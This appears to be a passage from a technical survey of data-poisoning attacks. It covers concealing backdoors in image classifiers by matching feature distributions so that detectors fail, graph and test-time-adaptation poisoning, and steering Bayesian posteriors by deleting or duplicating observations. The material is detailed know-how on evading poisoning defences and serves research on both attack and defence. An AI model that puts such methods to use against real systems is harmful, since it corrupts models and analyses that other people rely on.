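Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, used the sliced Wasserstein distance at the same layer and trained the trigger as well. Their trigger is faint noise, different for each image, that changes no pixel value by more than 0.01. They do not project the features onto random directions. They use the classifier's output weights, which give one direction $w_c$ for each of the $K$ classes:

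$$
D(\text{clean}, \text{triggered}) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} W_2^2\big(w_c^\top \varphi(\text{clean}),\ w_c^\top \varphi(\text{triggered})\big)\right)^{1/2},
$$

where $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance on a line. CIFAR-10 needs only ten directions, compared with the 1,000 to 10,000 random ones that a reliable estimate usually takes. When every triggered image was supposed to receive the same label, the backdoor worked on 99% of them in all four datasets.

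Both papers report results against activation clustering, a defence that reduces each image's features to a few numbers, then splits the images in each class into two clusters. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the clusters separate triggered from clean images, with 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for one no better than random. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Discriminator | Sliced Wasserstein |
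|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 |

The last column has the lowest values, but the change of loss function may not be the only cause. The first two columns use a white square, while the last uses learned noise, which may be easier to hide.

Doan and colleagues state that their distance is a valid metric between distributions, but it can be zero for distributions that differ, so the match can be incomplete even within the chosen layer. Their features have 512 dimensions, and the distance compares them along only ten directions, which leaves at least 502 dimensions unmatched. Differences in those dimensions do not affect the classifier's output, but a defender could still measure them.

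Both losses also compare triggered images with clean images of every class. If all triggered images must receive one label, the two sets cannot match, for the reason given above, so the matching term works against the backdoor. Comparing triggered images only with clean images of the attacker's chosen class avoids this conflict.

Tan and Shokri's concealment depends on their model, not on their data. In their test, a defender uses the compromised model's features to filter the training set, then trains a new model on what remains. When the defender filtered with activation clustering, the new models still gave the attacker's label to 74–96% of triggered images, compared with at most 1.9% when the first model was trained normally. But the normally trained models learned from the same poisoned data, and their features separated the poisons almost perfectly. A defender who has the data could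 therefore train a normal model first and use its features to filter.

An attacker may also choose an earlier layer so that a backdoor survives later changes to the model. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack on a "teacher", a pre-trained model that others adapt to their own tasks. The attacker picks a layer, optimises the colours of a small square so that images containing it have features like those of a chosen class at that layer, and then adjusts the model's weights to bring the features even closer. If the features match exactly, the match persists through any new layers a user trains on top, as long as the layers up to the matched one stay fixed.

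### Matching three layers

Xia and colleagues tested directly whether matching the last hidden layer is enough. Their attacker controls both the data and the training, while the defender has the finished model and about 200 clean images. They used four kinds of trigger: a patch, a blended image, stripes and a slight warping. They trained four networks (VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they divided into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. They added one triggered image for every ten clean ones.

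The experiments use features from three levels of each network: roughly halfway through, three quarters of the way through, and the last hidden layer. They do not cover the first half of any network.

#### Differences after ordinary training

They first measured the differences on models with ordinary training, before trying to remove them. At each level, they computed the MMD between triggered images and clean images of the attacker's class. As baselines, they used the MMD between two samples of clean images from that class and the MMD between that class and the nearest other class. The table gives the squared MMD for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the distance to the nearest other class in brackets.

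| Trigger | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.27 (0.16) | 0.38 (0.29) | 1.11 (2.06) |
| Blended image | 0.28 (0.19) | 0.39 (0.32) | 2.54 (2.41) |
| Stripes | 0.33 (0.17) | 0.50 (0.31) | 2.22 (2.60) |
| Warping | 0.42 (0.20) | 0.55 (0.31) | 1.93 (2.42) |

Two samples from the same class differed by only 0.01 or 0.02. At the first two levels, triggered images were farther from the clean images of the attacker's class than the nearest other class was. At the last level, this held for only one trigger. The raw values and the distances between classes both rise with depth, so the ratio to the bracketed figure is more informative. By that measure, the backdoor was most conspicuous at the first level in this network, although defences usually look at the last.

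On CelebA, the triggered images were farther away than the nearest class at all three levels. This held for every network and trigger under MMD, the energy distance and the sliced Wasserstein distance.

#### Adding MMD to the training loss

To remove the differences, Xia and colleagues added a term to the ordinary loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{clean} + \mathcal{L}_{trig} + \frac{\lambda}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \mathrm{MMD}^2\big(Z_i^{clean},\ Z_i^{trig}\big).
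$$

The first two terms train the model to predict the correct labels for clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones. $Z_i^{trig}$ contains the features of triggered images at level $i$, and $Z_i^{clean}$ contains those of clean images from the attacker's class only, so matching them does not conflict with the backdoor. The set $I$ lists the levels to match, either the last one or all three. The optimiser computes the matching term on each batch of 256 images. On CIFAR-10, a batch contains about 23 triggered images and 23 clean ones from the attacker's class, so each step relies on a rough estimate of the distance.

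With all three levels matched and $\lambda = 0.3$, average accuracy on clean images across the CIFAR-10 models fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 90.2%, and average attack success fell from 99.3% to 99.2%.

Xia and colleagues summarised the remaining differences by ranking the triggered images' distance against the two baselines. A rank of 3 means the triggered images are farther than the nearest other class, and a rank of 2 means they lie between the baselines. The ranks below are averages over the three distances and all the CIFAR-10 models.

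| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.79 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| MMD at level 3 only | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| MMD at all three levels | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

Matching the last level lowered the rank somewhat one level earlier but not at the first level, where it rose slightly. This is what one would expect if the network merges the two groups late, as in the two-unit example. A rank of 2 is a modest standard, however, because it means only that triggered images are closer than the nearest other class. They may still be distinguishable from clean ones.

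#### What the defences found

Xia and colleagues then applied three detection methods at each level: activation clustering, spectral signatures and subspace reconstruction. Spectral signatures scores images by how far they lie along the direction in which the features vary most. Subspace reconstruction finds the main directions of variation in 200 clean images and flags images that those directions describe poorly. The researchers measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that have a trigger with the share of triggered images that the method flags. All the scores below are for PreActResNet-18, averaged over the triggers, with a sample size of 500 and equal numbers of triggered and clean images.

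When only the last level was matched, a defender could still detect the poisoned data by examining the first level. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering scored 0.962 at that level, spectral signatures 0.985 and subspace reconstruction 0.867. On CelebA, the scores were 0.977, 0.998 and 0.856, respectively. Matching all three levels removed this option, as the activation clustering scores show.

| Data and training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
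|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, MMD at three levels | 0.598 | 0.546 | 0.645 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| CelebA, MMD at three levels | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

When half the images have a trigger, a defence with an F1 score of 0.6 does worse than flagging every image, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Activation clustering scored below 0.667 at every level. The other two methods gave similar results, and detection fell with every kernel that Xia and colleagues tried.

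The match did not protect against Neural Cleanse, a defence that does not use differences between features. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to that class. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct the patch trigger from models with three matched levels, presumably because a small patch still changed the model's answer. Its second step, which disables the units that respond most to the trigger, became less effective, and on most CelebA models it destroyed accuracy along with the backdoor.

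These results show that matching only the last hidden layer is not enough. They don't show how many layers an attacker needs to match, because Xia and colleagues matched either one level or three, and never the first level alone. A defender could also inspect a layer between the matched ones or in the first half of the network.

### When the attacker controls only the data

An attacker who only supplies images cannot add a term to the victim's loss. Xia and colleagues made a preliminary attempt at an attack in this harder setting. They optimised a trigger on a clean, trained model so that the model would give triggered images the attacker's label and their features would be close to those of clean images. They then put the trigger into a training set and trained a new model in the ordinary way. They report that this was "not easy", because the new model could always reach weights that fitted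 the labels more easily and concealed the trigger less well.

Ordinary training does nothing to preserve the match. The match holds for the clean model's features, but the victim's network learns new features from data in which the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly. Even a faint trigger can then become a strong feature.

Doan and colleagues' method is an intermediate case, in which the matching term shapes the trigger while the classifier minimises only the usual losses on clean and triggered images. On CIFAR-10 they trained the two in alternation for 50 epochs, then fixed the trigger and trained only the classifier for another 450. The features still overlapped at the end, so a suitable trigger may keep the groups together through much further training. But that classifier started from weights that had developed alongside the trigger, which a data-only attacker cannot arrange.

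#### Poisons with correct labels

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, reduced the separation by changing only the data, without any matching loss. They give intuitive reasons why triggered images usually form their own cluster: the network needs a strong trigger signal to override everything else in the image, and it learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the main task.

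Their attacks weaken both effects. Some poisons carry the trigger and the attacker's label, as usual. Others carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the image. The poisons also carry weakened and varied versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full version only once the model is in use. In the blended variant, each poison contains a random half of the trigger's 16 pieces at 15% opacity, whereas the final attack uses all 16 at 20%. These are not clean-label attacks, because the poisons with the attacker's label are visibly mislabeled.

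Qi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images that carried the attacker's label. They measured the separation between poisoned and clean images at the last hidden layer with the silhouette score, which is lower when the clusters overlap more. The score was between 0.26 and 0.47 for six earlier attacks, but 0.11 for the blended variant of their attack and 0.09 for the patch variant. The patch variant succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images and the blended variant on 76.5%.

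The correctly labelled poisons reduce both the attack's success and its visibility. The next table shows this for the blended variant against SPECTRE, a stronger version of spectral signatures. The last column gives the attack's success after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains.

| Correctly labelled poisons | Attack success | Poisons SPECTRE removed | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
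| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The method also depends on using few poisons. When 1,000 poisons carried the attacker's label, the features separated much more clearly, because even weakened triggers form a regular pattern when there are that many.

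Qi and colleagues did not remove the difference entirely. When they fitted a linear boundary using knowledge of which images were poisons, the two groups still had visibly different distributions. In their view, attackers have made the features indistinguishable only by controlling the training, and they leave open whether data alone can do it. They also measured the last hidden layer, which was not the layer where the backdoor stood out most in Xia and colleagues' experiments.

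#### Matching inputs instead of features

A data-only attacker can avoid the problem of retraining by matching something that the victim does not learn. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Their trigger is a group of at most three new nodes that the attacker attaches to an existing one. In earlier attacks, a generator chose the new nodes' attributes freely and usually made them extreme, because the victim's model memorises extreme values easily. These values also made the new nodes easy to find.

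Zhang and colleagues conceal the trigger by matching input attributes. They train the generator against a discriminator that tries to distinguish generated nodes from clean ones. The discriminator sees only typical clean nodes, because the generator could otherwise fool it by imitating outliers in the real data. A second loss, meant to make the attack succeed, matches hidden features. It causes a surrogate network to give the poisoned nodes features similar to one another and to those of nodes in the attacker's class.

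The experiments tested the attack on four graphs and three types of victim network. Without a defence, it succeeded on 93–97% of nodes, about as often as the two best earlier attacks, GTA and UGBA. The defender then removed the 3% of nodes that an outlier detector found most unusual. This reduced the success rate of both earlier attacks to zero, while the new attack still succeeded on 92–95% of nodes. When the new attack was run without its discriminator, the detector removed almost all the triggers.

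The attack works without control of training because node attributes are part of the data, and the victim's training cannot change them. The attacker also has more freedom than in the frog attack, since a new node does not have to stay within a small distance of an existing one. The outlier detector examines attributes and links rather than the victim's hidden layers, so the result does not show that the triggered nodes would escape activation clustering.

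### Models that adapt while in use

Some models continue to learn after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a model uses each batch of unlabeled inputs to update some of its weights, so that it can better handle inputs that differ from its training data. Anyone who can submit inputs can therefore try to poison the model and make it less accurate for other users.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies assumed too powerful an attacker. One earlier attack, DIA, uses the model's current weights and chooses poisons by the error they cause on other users' inputs in the same batch. Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the architecture and the initial weights, cannot see other users' inputs and submits only part of the stream. The attacker trains a surrogate to reproduce the model's answers to the attacker's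 queries, then uses the surrogate to craft poisons.

The attacker cannot see other users' inputs and so measures the attack loss on the poisons instead. Su and colleagues reason that the result will carry over to those inputs if they have the same distribution as the poisons. The earlier total variation bound supports this reasoning for any loss between 0 and 1. To match the distributions, they add a term that keeps the poisons' features consistent with those of clean inputs. Without this term, the poisons' features just before the final layer moved far from those of clean inputs, and the attack was less effective.

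The attack would fail if the poisons had exactly the same distribution as clean inputs, because adapting to them would then have the same effect on average as adapting to clean inputs. The attacker needs features similar enough for the loss to carry over, but different enough to push the weights in a harmful direction.

Matching the intermediate layers also prevents poisons from doing harm through batch statistics. Many adapting models normalise the values at several layers by the mean and variance of the current batch. If poisons make up half a batch and their mean at such a layer is 0.4 higher than that of the other inputs, the batch mean rises by 0.2, which affects how the model processes everyone's inputs. Poisons with a matched mean and variance do not cause this shift, so they can do harm only through the weight updates. Su and colleagues consider harm through weight updates the more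 realistic threat, because poisons that exploit the statistics of one batch may have no effect on the next.

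## Experiments on the choice of kernel

An attacker who uses MMD has to choose a kernel as well as a layer. Two studies have varied the kernel in an attack loss. Xia and colleagues hide a backdoor by matching the features of triggered and clean images while training the network, and Gaussian kernels hid it best. Naveiro and colleagues delete and duplicate observations to match distributions of model parameters, with the aim of changing what a statistician concludes. In their experiments, a linear kernel on one chosen quantity moved that quantity furthest.

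### Gaussian and linear kernels for hiding a backdoor

Xia and colleagues tried ten kernels on PreActResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and the patch trigger. They used three single Gaussians (with widths of 1/2, 1 and 2), six sums of three to seven Gaussians (the broadest with widths from 1/27 to 27) and the linear kernel. They ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and subspace reconstruction on each model. Every kernel made detection much less accurate, though the linear kernel had the smallest effect. Because they tested only one network and one trigger and published the scores only as a chart, the ranking is less certain than their main results.

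The widths are probably multiples of a typical distance between features. After ordinary training, the squared energy distances between triggered and clean images in this network range from about 1,800 to 3,500, so by the formula for the energy distance, the average distance between a triggered and a clean image is at least 900. A Gaussian with an absolute width of 2 would give such a pair a similarity of zero and provide no gradient. If the widths are relative, all three single Gaussians have widths close to what the median heuristic would choose, and the experiment does not test how a badly chosen bandwidth performs.

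#### Do infinite dimensions explain the difference?

Xia and colleagues believe that Gaussian kernels did better because they map features into infinitely many dimensions, which makes the MMD more accurate. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine which differences a kernel detects. For example, a Gaussian kernel applied to only the first of 512 features also maps into infinitely many dimensions, yet it ignores the other 511.

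*Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) gives a better criterion for bounded, continuous kernels that depend only on the difference $u - v$. Such a kernel is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform covers all frequencies. The sinc kernel has an infinite-dimensional map, but its Fourier transform covers only a limited band, so it can miss differences between distributions. *On a link between kernel mean maps and Fraunhofer diffraction* (2013) adds that the sinc kernel still separates any two distributions confined to a bounded region.

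Sriperumbudur and colleagues also prove that even a characteristic kernel can give a tiny MMD for distributions that differ substantially. In the squared MMD, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $\sigma$ weights differences at frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. This weight is about 0.82 for a ripple in the density that repeats every $10\sigma$, but only about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for one that repeats every $\sigma$. The bandwidth therefore matters more in practice than the number of dimensions.

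An attacker can get nearly the same loss with finitely many dimensions. *Deep Mean Maps* (2015) describes a standard approximation that replaces the Gaussian kernel with a dot product of finitely many random cosine features. With enough features, training should give almost the same result. Each training batch also contains only about 46 relevant images, half of them triggered, and 46-dimensional vectors can reproduce any kernel's similarities among 46 points.

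A simpler explanation is that the linear kernel does not capture differences in spread that the detection methods can use. Suppose triggered and clean images have the same mean features, but along one direction the triggered images have a standard deviation of 3 and the clean images have a standard deviation of 1. The linear MMD is then zero, but spectral signatures would still find this direction and give triggered images an average score of 9, compared with 1 for clean images.

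The scale of the features may also matter, because this attacker trains the network. Dividing all the features at one level by 10 divides the squared linear MMD by 100, and the next layer can scale the features back up. This lowers the loss without making the two groups overlap any more. A Gaussian kernel whose width is a multiple of the typical distance prevents this, because its width shrinks with the features.

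Xia and colleagues did not include a quadratic kernel, which would help to separate these explanations. Its feature map has only 131,841 dimensions for 512 features, but it compares variances and correlations as well as means. If it hid the backdoor as well as a Gaussian kernel does, infinite dimensions could not be the reason for the Gaussian kernel's success.

### Steering a Bayesian posterior

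Bayesian analysts start with a prior distribution over a model's parameters $\theta$ and update it with data to get the posterior. In the attack by Naveiro and colleagues, the attacker gets the $n$ observations $X_1, \dots, X_n$ before the analyst does and gives each one a whole-number weight $w_i$. A weight of 0 deletes the observation, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it. The analyst notices nothing and computes the weighted posterior

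$$
\pi_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid \theta)^{w_i},
$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(X_i \mid \theta)$ the likelihood, the probability of an observation under given parameters. The attacker can make at most $B$ deletions and additions in total and knows the data, the prior and the likelihood.

The loss is the squared MMD between $\pi_w$ and a target distribution $\pi_A$. In the frog attack, the attacker changes pixels to move the points that the MMD compares. Here the points are draws of $\theta$, which the attacker can't move. Changing a weight only makes some parameter values more probable and others less.

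#### The gradient as a covariance

The effect of a weight on the average of any function $h$ of the parameters is

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h(\theta)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(h(\theta),\ \log p(X_i \mid \theta)\big).
$$

Giving an observation more weight raises the average of $h$ if the parameter values that make the observation likely also tend to have a high $h$. Applying this rule to the MMD gives

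$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(g(\theta),\ \log p(X_i \mid \theta)\big), \qquad g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(\theta,\theta_w) - k(\theta,\theta_A)\big].
$$

Here $\theta_w$ is drawn from the weighted posterior and $\theta_A$ from the target, and the average is over both draws with $\theta$ fixed. Up to a constant factor, $g$ is the witness function from before. With a Gaussian kernel, it is high where the current posterior puts too much probability relative to the target. Gradient descent lowers the weights of observations that support those parameter values and raises the weights of observations that count against them. The attacker can estimate the gradient from random draws of $\theta$, so the method works even when the posterior has no usable formula.

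#### A kernel for selected quantities

Often the attacker cares about only a few quantities $h_1(\theta), \dots, h_J(\theta)$, such as one regression coefficient. The moment kernel compares only their averages:

$$
k(\theta,\theta') = \sum_{j=1}^J h_j(\theta)\,h_j(\theta'), \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_{j=1}^J \Delta_j^2, \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[h_j(\theta)] - m_j .
$$

The attacker chooses only the target values $m_j$. The gradient becomes

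$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\sum_{j=1}^J \Delta_j\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}\big(h_j(\theta),\ \log p(X_i \mid \theta)\big).
$$

Suppose an analyst estimates an unknown mean $\theta$ from the measurements 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a noise variance of 1 and a flat prior. The posterior mean is 2 and the posterior variance is 1/5. An attacker wants a posterior mean of 1.5, so $\Delta = 0.5$. The covariance for a measurement $x$ is $(x-2)/5$, which is 0.4 for the measurement 4. The gradient for that measurement is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, which is positive, so the attacker should reduce the measurement's weight. Based on the covariance, deleting it should lower the mean by 0.4. The mean actually drops by 0.5, to 1.5, because each deletion also changes the influence of the remaining measurements.

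The attacker therefore benefits from recalculating the gradient as the posterior changes. Naveiro and colleagues used a one-shot baseline that ranks all observations once and changes the top $B$. Their main methods allow fractional weights, draw new samples from the posterior at every step and round the weights at the end. The squared MMD is generally not convex in the weights, so their convergence theorem concerns only stationary points, where no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order. With a fixed number of samples per step, the theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point.

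### One coefficient or the whole posterior

Naveiro and colleagues compared the two kernels in a regression with 200 simulated observations and two covariates with a correlation of 0.8. On the clean data, the posterior means of the coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were about 2 and −0.8. The attacker wanted to move the mean of $\beta_1$ to 0.

The moment kernel used only $\beta_1$. The Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth from the median heuristic, needed a complete target distribution, so Naveiro and colleagues took the clean posterior and changed only the mean of $\beta_1$. The table gives approximate results after 100 changes, with at most two copies of any observation. The budget of 100 changes is deliberately large, equal to half the number of observations.

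| Posterior | Mean of $\beta_1$ | Mean of $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2 | −0.8 |
| After the attack with the moment kernel | 0 | 0.7 |
| After the attack with the Gaussian kernel | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Target for the Gaussian kernel | 0 | −0.8 |

The moment kernel moved $\beta_1$ to its target but also shifted $\beta_2$. The Gaussian kernel left $\beta_2$ largely unchanged but moved $\beta_1$ only three quarters of the way. These results come from the iterative methods, which reached nearly the same loss. The one-shot method did worse with both kernels.

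#### Why the other coefficient moves

The positive correlation between the covariates explains most of this difference. The data determine their combined effect much better than their separate effects, so a lower $\beta_1$ with a higher $\beta_2$ fits almost as well. The plausible values therefore form a narrow ridge, and moving the posterior along it takes less reweighting than moving it off the ridge.

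With a weak prior and covariates of equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the easiest way to lower $\beta_1$ by one unit raises $\beta_2$ by about $\rho$. Lowering $\beta_1$ by 2 should then raise $\beta_2$ by about 1.6, and the moment kernel raised it by about 1.5. In units of the posterior's own spread, holding $\beta_2$ fixed makes the required shift longer by a factor of

$$
\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .
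$$

This factor is 1.02 for $\rho = 0.2$, 1.67 for $\rho = 0.8$ and 3.2 for $\rho = 0.95$. It doesn't give the number of observations to change, but it is consistent with the results of the experiments that varied the correlation. At $\rho = 0.2$ the two kernels moved $\beta_1$ equally well, and the gap between them widened as the correlation rose. At $\rho = 0.95$ the moment kernel overshot its target with large budgets, which Naveiro and colleagues attribute to rounding the weights.

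The two kernels also had different tasks. The Gaussian target fixed $\beta_2$, the noise variance, and the shape of the posterior, while the moment kernel left all of these free. An attacker could add $\beta_2$ to the moment kernel as a second quantity, and a Gaussian kernel that depends only on $\beta_1$ would need a target distribution only for $\beta_1$. The experiment thus shows that preserving the rest of the posterior weakens the attack, but not that Gaussian kernels are inherently weaker.

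#### Changing the uncertainty instead

Naveiro and colleagues also tried to raise the posterior variance of $\beta_1$ from 0.014 to 0.5 without moving its mean $\bar\beta_1$, which was about 2. They considered two moment kernels, both of which included $\beta_1$ to hold the mean in place. One added $\beta_1^2$ and the other added $(\beta_1 - \bar\beta_1)^2$.

Both losses are zero for the same posteriors, but only the second kernel, the centred square, worked. The average of $\beta_1^2$ rises with the variance, but it also rises when the mean moves away from zero, and the mean is much easier to change. A shift of 0.11 in the mean removes 94% of the loss without widening the posterior. With this kernel, the attack shifted the mean in its first step and then stalled, and the variance never rose above its clean value. With the centred square, the same shift hardly affects the loss, so the gradient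 leads towards a wider posterior. Knowing which posteriors minimise a loss is therefore not enough to predict how an optimiser will behave before it reaches one.

With the centred square, 100 changes raised the variance to as much as 0.28 and kept the mean within about 0.15 of its clean value. With the same optimiser, the Gaussian kernel reached a variance of 0.15. Its target also required the correlation between the two coefficients to weaken from −0.77 to −0.13. Making the covariates less correlated would weaken it, but would also shrink the variance of $\beta_1$. The attack could not both raise the variance and weaken the correlation, which ended at −0.89, further from the target than it started.

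### A soil survey and a radon decision

The experiments on real data used only the moment kernel, so they do not compare kernels, but they do show how few changes such an attack needs. They also required sampling from posteriors that have no closed form.

One dataset contained zinc measurements from 152 sites along the river Meuse. In the clean analysis, frequent flooding was associated with higher zinc levels. The coefficient had a posterior mean of 0.42 and a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A developer might want to hide this link, because it could justify limits on building in flood-prone areas. After the attacker deleted 20 sites, or 13% of the data, the mean fell to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. Some other coefficients also changed, but less.

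A simpler attack deleted the 20 sites that individually support the flooding effect most strongly. This left a median of 0.27 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.48, still entirely above zero. Only eight of those sites were among the 20 that the optimised attack deleted. The optimised attack also accounted for how the flooding indicator interacts with the other covariates and with the similarity of neighbouring sites.

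The other dataset covered radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across Minnesota. A regulator must decide whether to require radon removal in a new home in Lake County, at a cost of 2,000. Under the clean posterior, the expected health cost of doing nothing was 2,188, so removal was the better choice. The attacker wanted to reverse this decision but could delete only the records of homes in other counties.

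The moment kernel used the health cost minus the removal cost. This difference averaged 188 on the clean data, and any negative average reverses the decision. Naveiro and colleagues set the target at −50 to leave a safety margin. Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data, brought the average to −24, which missed the target but still reversed the decision. Deleting six homes did not reverse it.

Homes in other counties matter because the model shares information between counties. The deletions lowered the predicted radon level in Lake County and the estimated variation between homes. Less variation lowers the expected cost because very high radon levels become less likely. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision on clean data was fairly close there, so seven deletions would not reverse every decision.

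In this attack, a small enough MMD guarantees success. For a single quantity, the MMD is the distance between its average and the target. Any distance below 50 keeps the average negative, and the final distance was 26. The frog attack has no such guarantee because its loss does not include the victim's decision. Naveiro and colleagues were able to put the decision into the kernel because they assumed that the attacker knows the analyst's model and how the regulator weighs costs.

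### The earlier attack with KL divergence

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, introduced the same deletions and duplications but minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the weighted posterior. Apart from a constant, this is

$$
\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A \,\|\, \pi_w) = \log Z(w) - \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\log p(X_i \mid \theta)] + \text{constant},
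$$

where $Z(w)$ is the factor that makes the weighted posterior integrate to 1. Its gradient is

$$
\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\log p(X_i \mid \theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\log p(X_i \mid \theta)].
$$

The loss's matrix of second derivatives is the covariance matrix of the $n$ log-likelihoods. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex and has no local minima worse than the best solution. This holds for fractional weights, but rounding them can still make the result worse. Rounding probably explains why the divergence rose again beyond 40 changes when Carreau and colleagues tested the rounding methods on 100 simulated observations.

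The gradient also shows why the KL attack needs a target for all the parameters, even when the attacker is interested in only one coefficient. It compares the average log-likelihood of each observation under the two distributions, and these log-likelihoods normally depend on all the parameters. The attack therefore matches averages too, but the data and the model determine which ones.

In a regression on 404 Boston house prices, Carreau and colleagues wanted to make the number of rooms appear irrelevant. To construct a complete target posterior, they fitted the model, set the coefficient for rooms to zero, simulated a new dataset from the altered model and computed the posterior from that dataset. With 30 changes, about 7% of the data, the coefficient for rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8, while the one for house age hardly moved.

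Even with a complete target, an attack can still change other things. Carreau and colleagues also attacked data from a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. The estimated effect on profit was originally −4.71, with a credible interval that included zero. Deleting or duplicating 20 observations changed the estimate to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. The estimated noise level also changed substantially.

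The KL and MMD attacks used different datasets and targets, so these results don't show which loss needs fewer changes. Mathematically, the trade-off is that the KL loss is convex but requires a full target distribution, whereas the MMD loss lets the attacker choose what to specify but may lead the optimiser to a poor solution.

### Hiding, steering and clean-label images

The two kernel comparisons suggest that the best kernel depends on the attacker's goal. To hide a backdoor from several detectors, the attacker has to remove many kinds of difference, since any that remains may reveal the poisons. A kernel that compares more than averages is useful for this. To change a single coefficient, the attacker can ignore most differences, and matching them anyway uses up part of a limited budget. But the evidence is thin, since the backdoor comparison used one network and one trigger, and the coefficient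 comparison used mostly one small simulated regression.

For the frog attack, this reasoning favours a kernel with few requirements, such as the linear kernel of Bullseye Polytope. The analogy is incomplete, though, because the moment kernel measures, in the analyst's own model, exactly the quantity that the attacker wants to change, while the mean features of five ships in a surrogate network are only a proxy for the victim model's output. Matching other properties of the features might make that proxy better or worse.

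No published experiment appears to have compared kernels for clean-label image poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues compared mean matching with Convex Polytope and with unequal weights on the poisons, but all of these losses use weighted averages of the original features. It is not known whether a quadratic or Gaussian kernel would improve the attack, particularly when the targets are several views of one object.

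## Cost and success compared with bi-level and gradient-matching attacks

A richer kernel would add almost no time to crafting image poisons, because nearly all the computation goes into running images through neural networks. Attacks differ in how many images they run, how often, and through how many networks. MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, two attacks on victims who train from scratch, differ in computation by a factor of more than a hundred.

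### MetaPoison: looking two training steps ahead

MetaPoison replaces the complete training run in the bi-level problem with a few steps, normally two. Starting from a surrogate's weights $\theta_0$, Huang and colleagues compute

$$
\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(C \cup P;\, \theta_0), \qquad
\theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{train}(C \cup P;\, \theta_1),
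$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and then adjust the poisons to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x_t, y_{adv}; \theta_2)$. The weights $\theta_2$ depend on the poisons' pixels because the poisons took part in both steps, so backpropagation through the steps gives the gradient.

Two training steps from one set of weights don't reliably predict the result of a whole training run, so Huang and colleagues average the loss over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training, from newly initialised to trained for 23 epochs (passes over the training data). After each update to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any that reaches the end of its training restarts from new random weights. They update the poisons 60 times in total.

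The number of surrogates matters more than the number of steps. Poisons crafted on a single surrogate were ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 surrogates. One step gave worse poisons than two, but two to nine steps worked about equally well.

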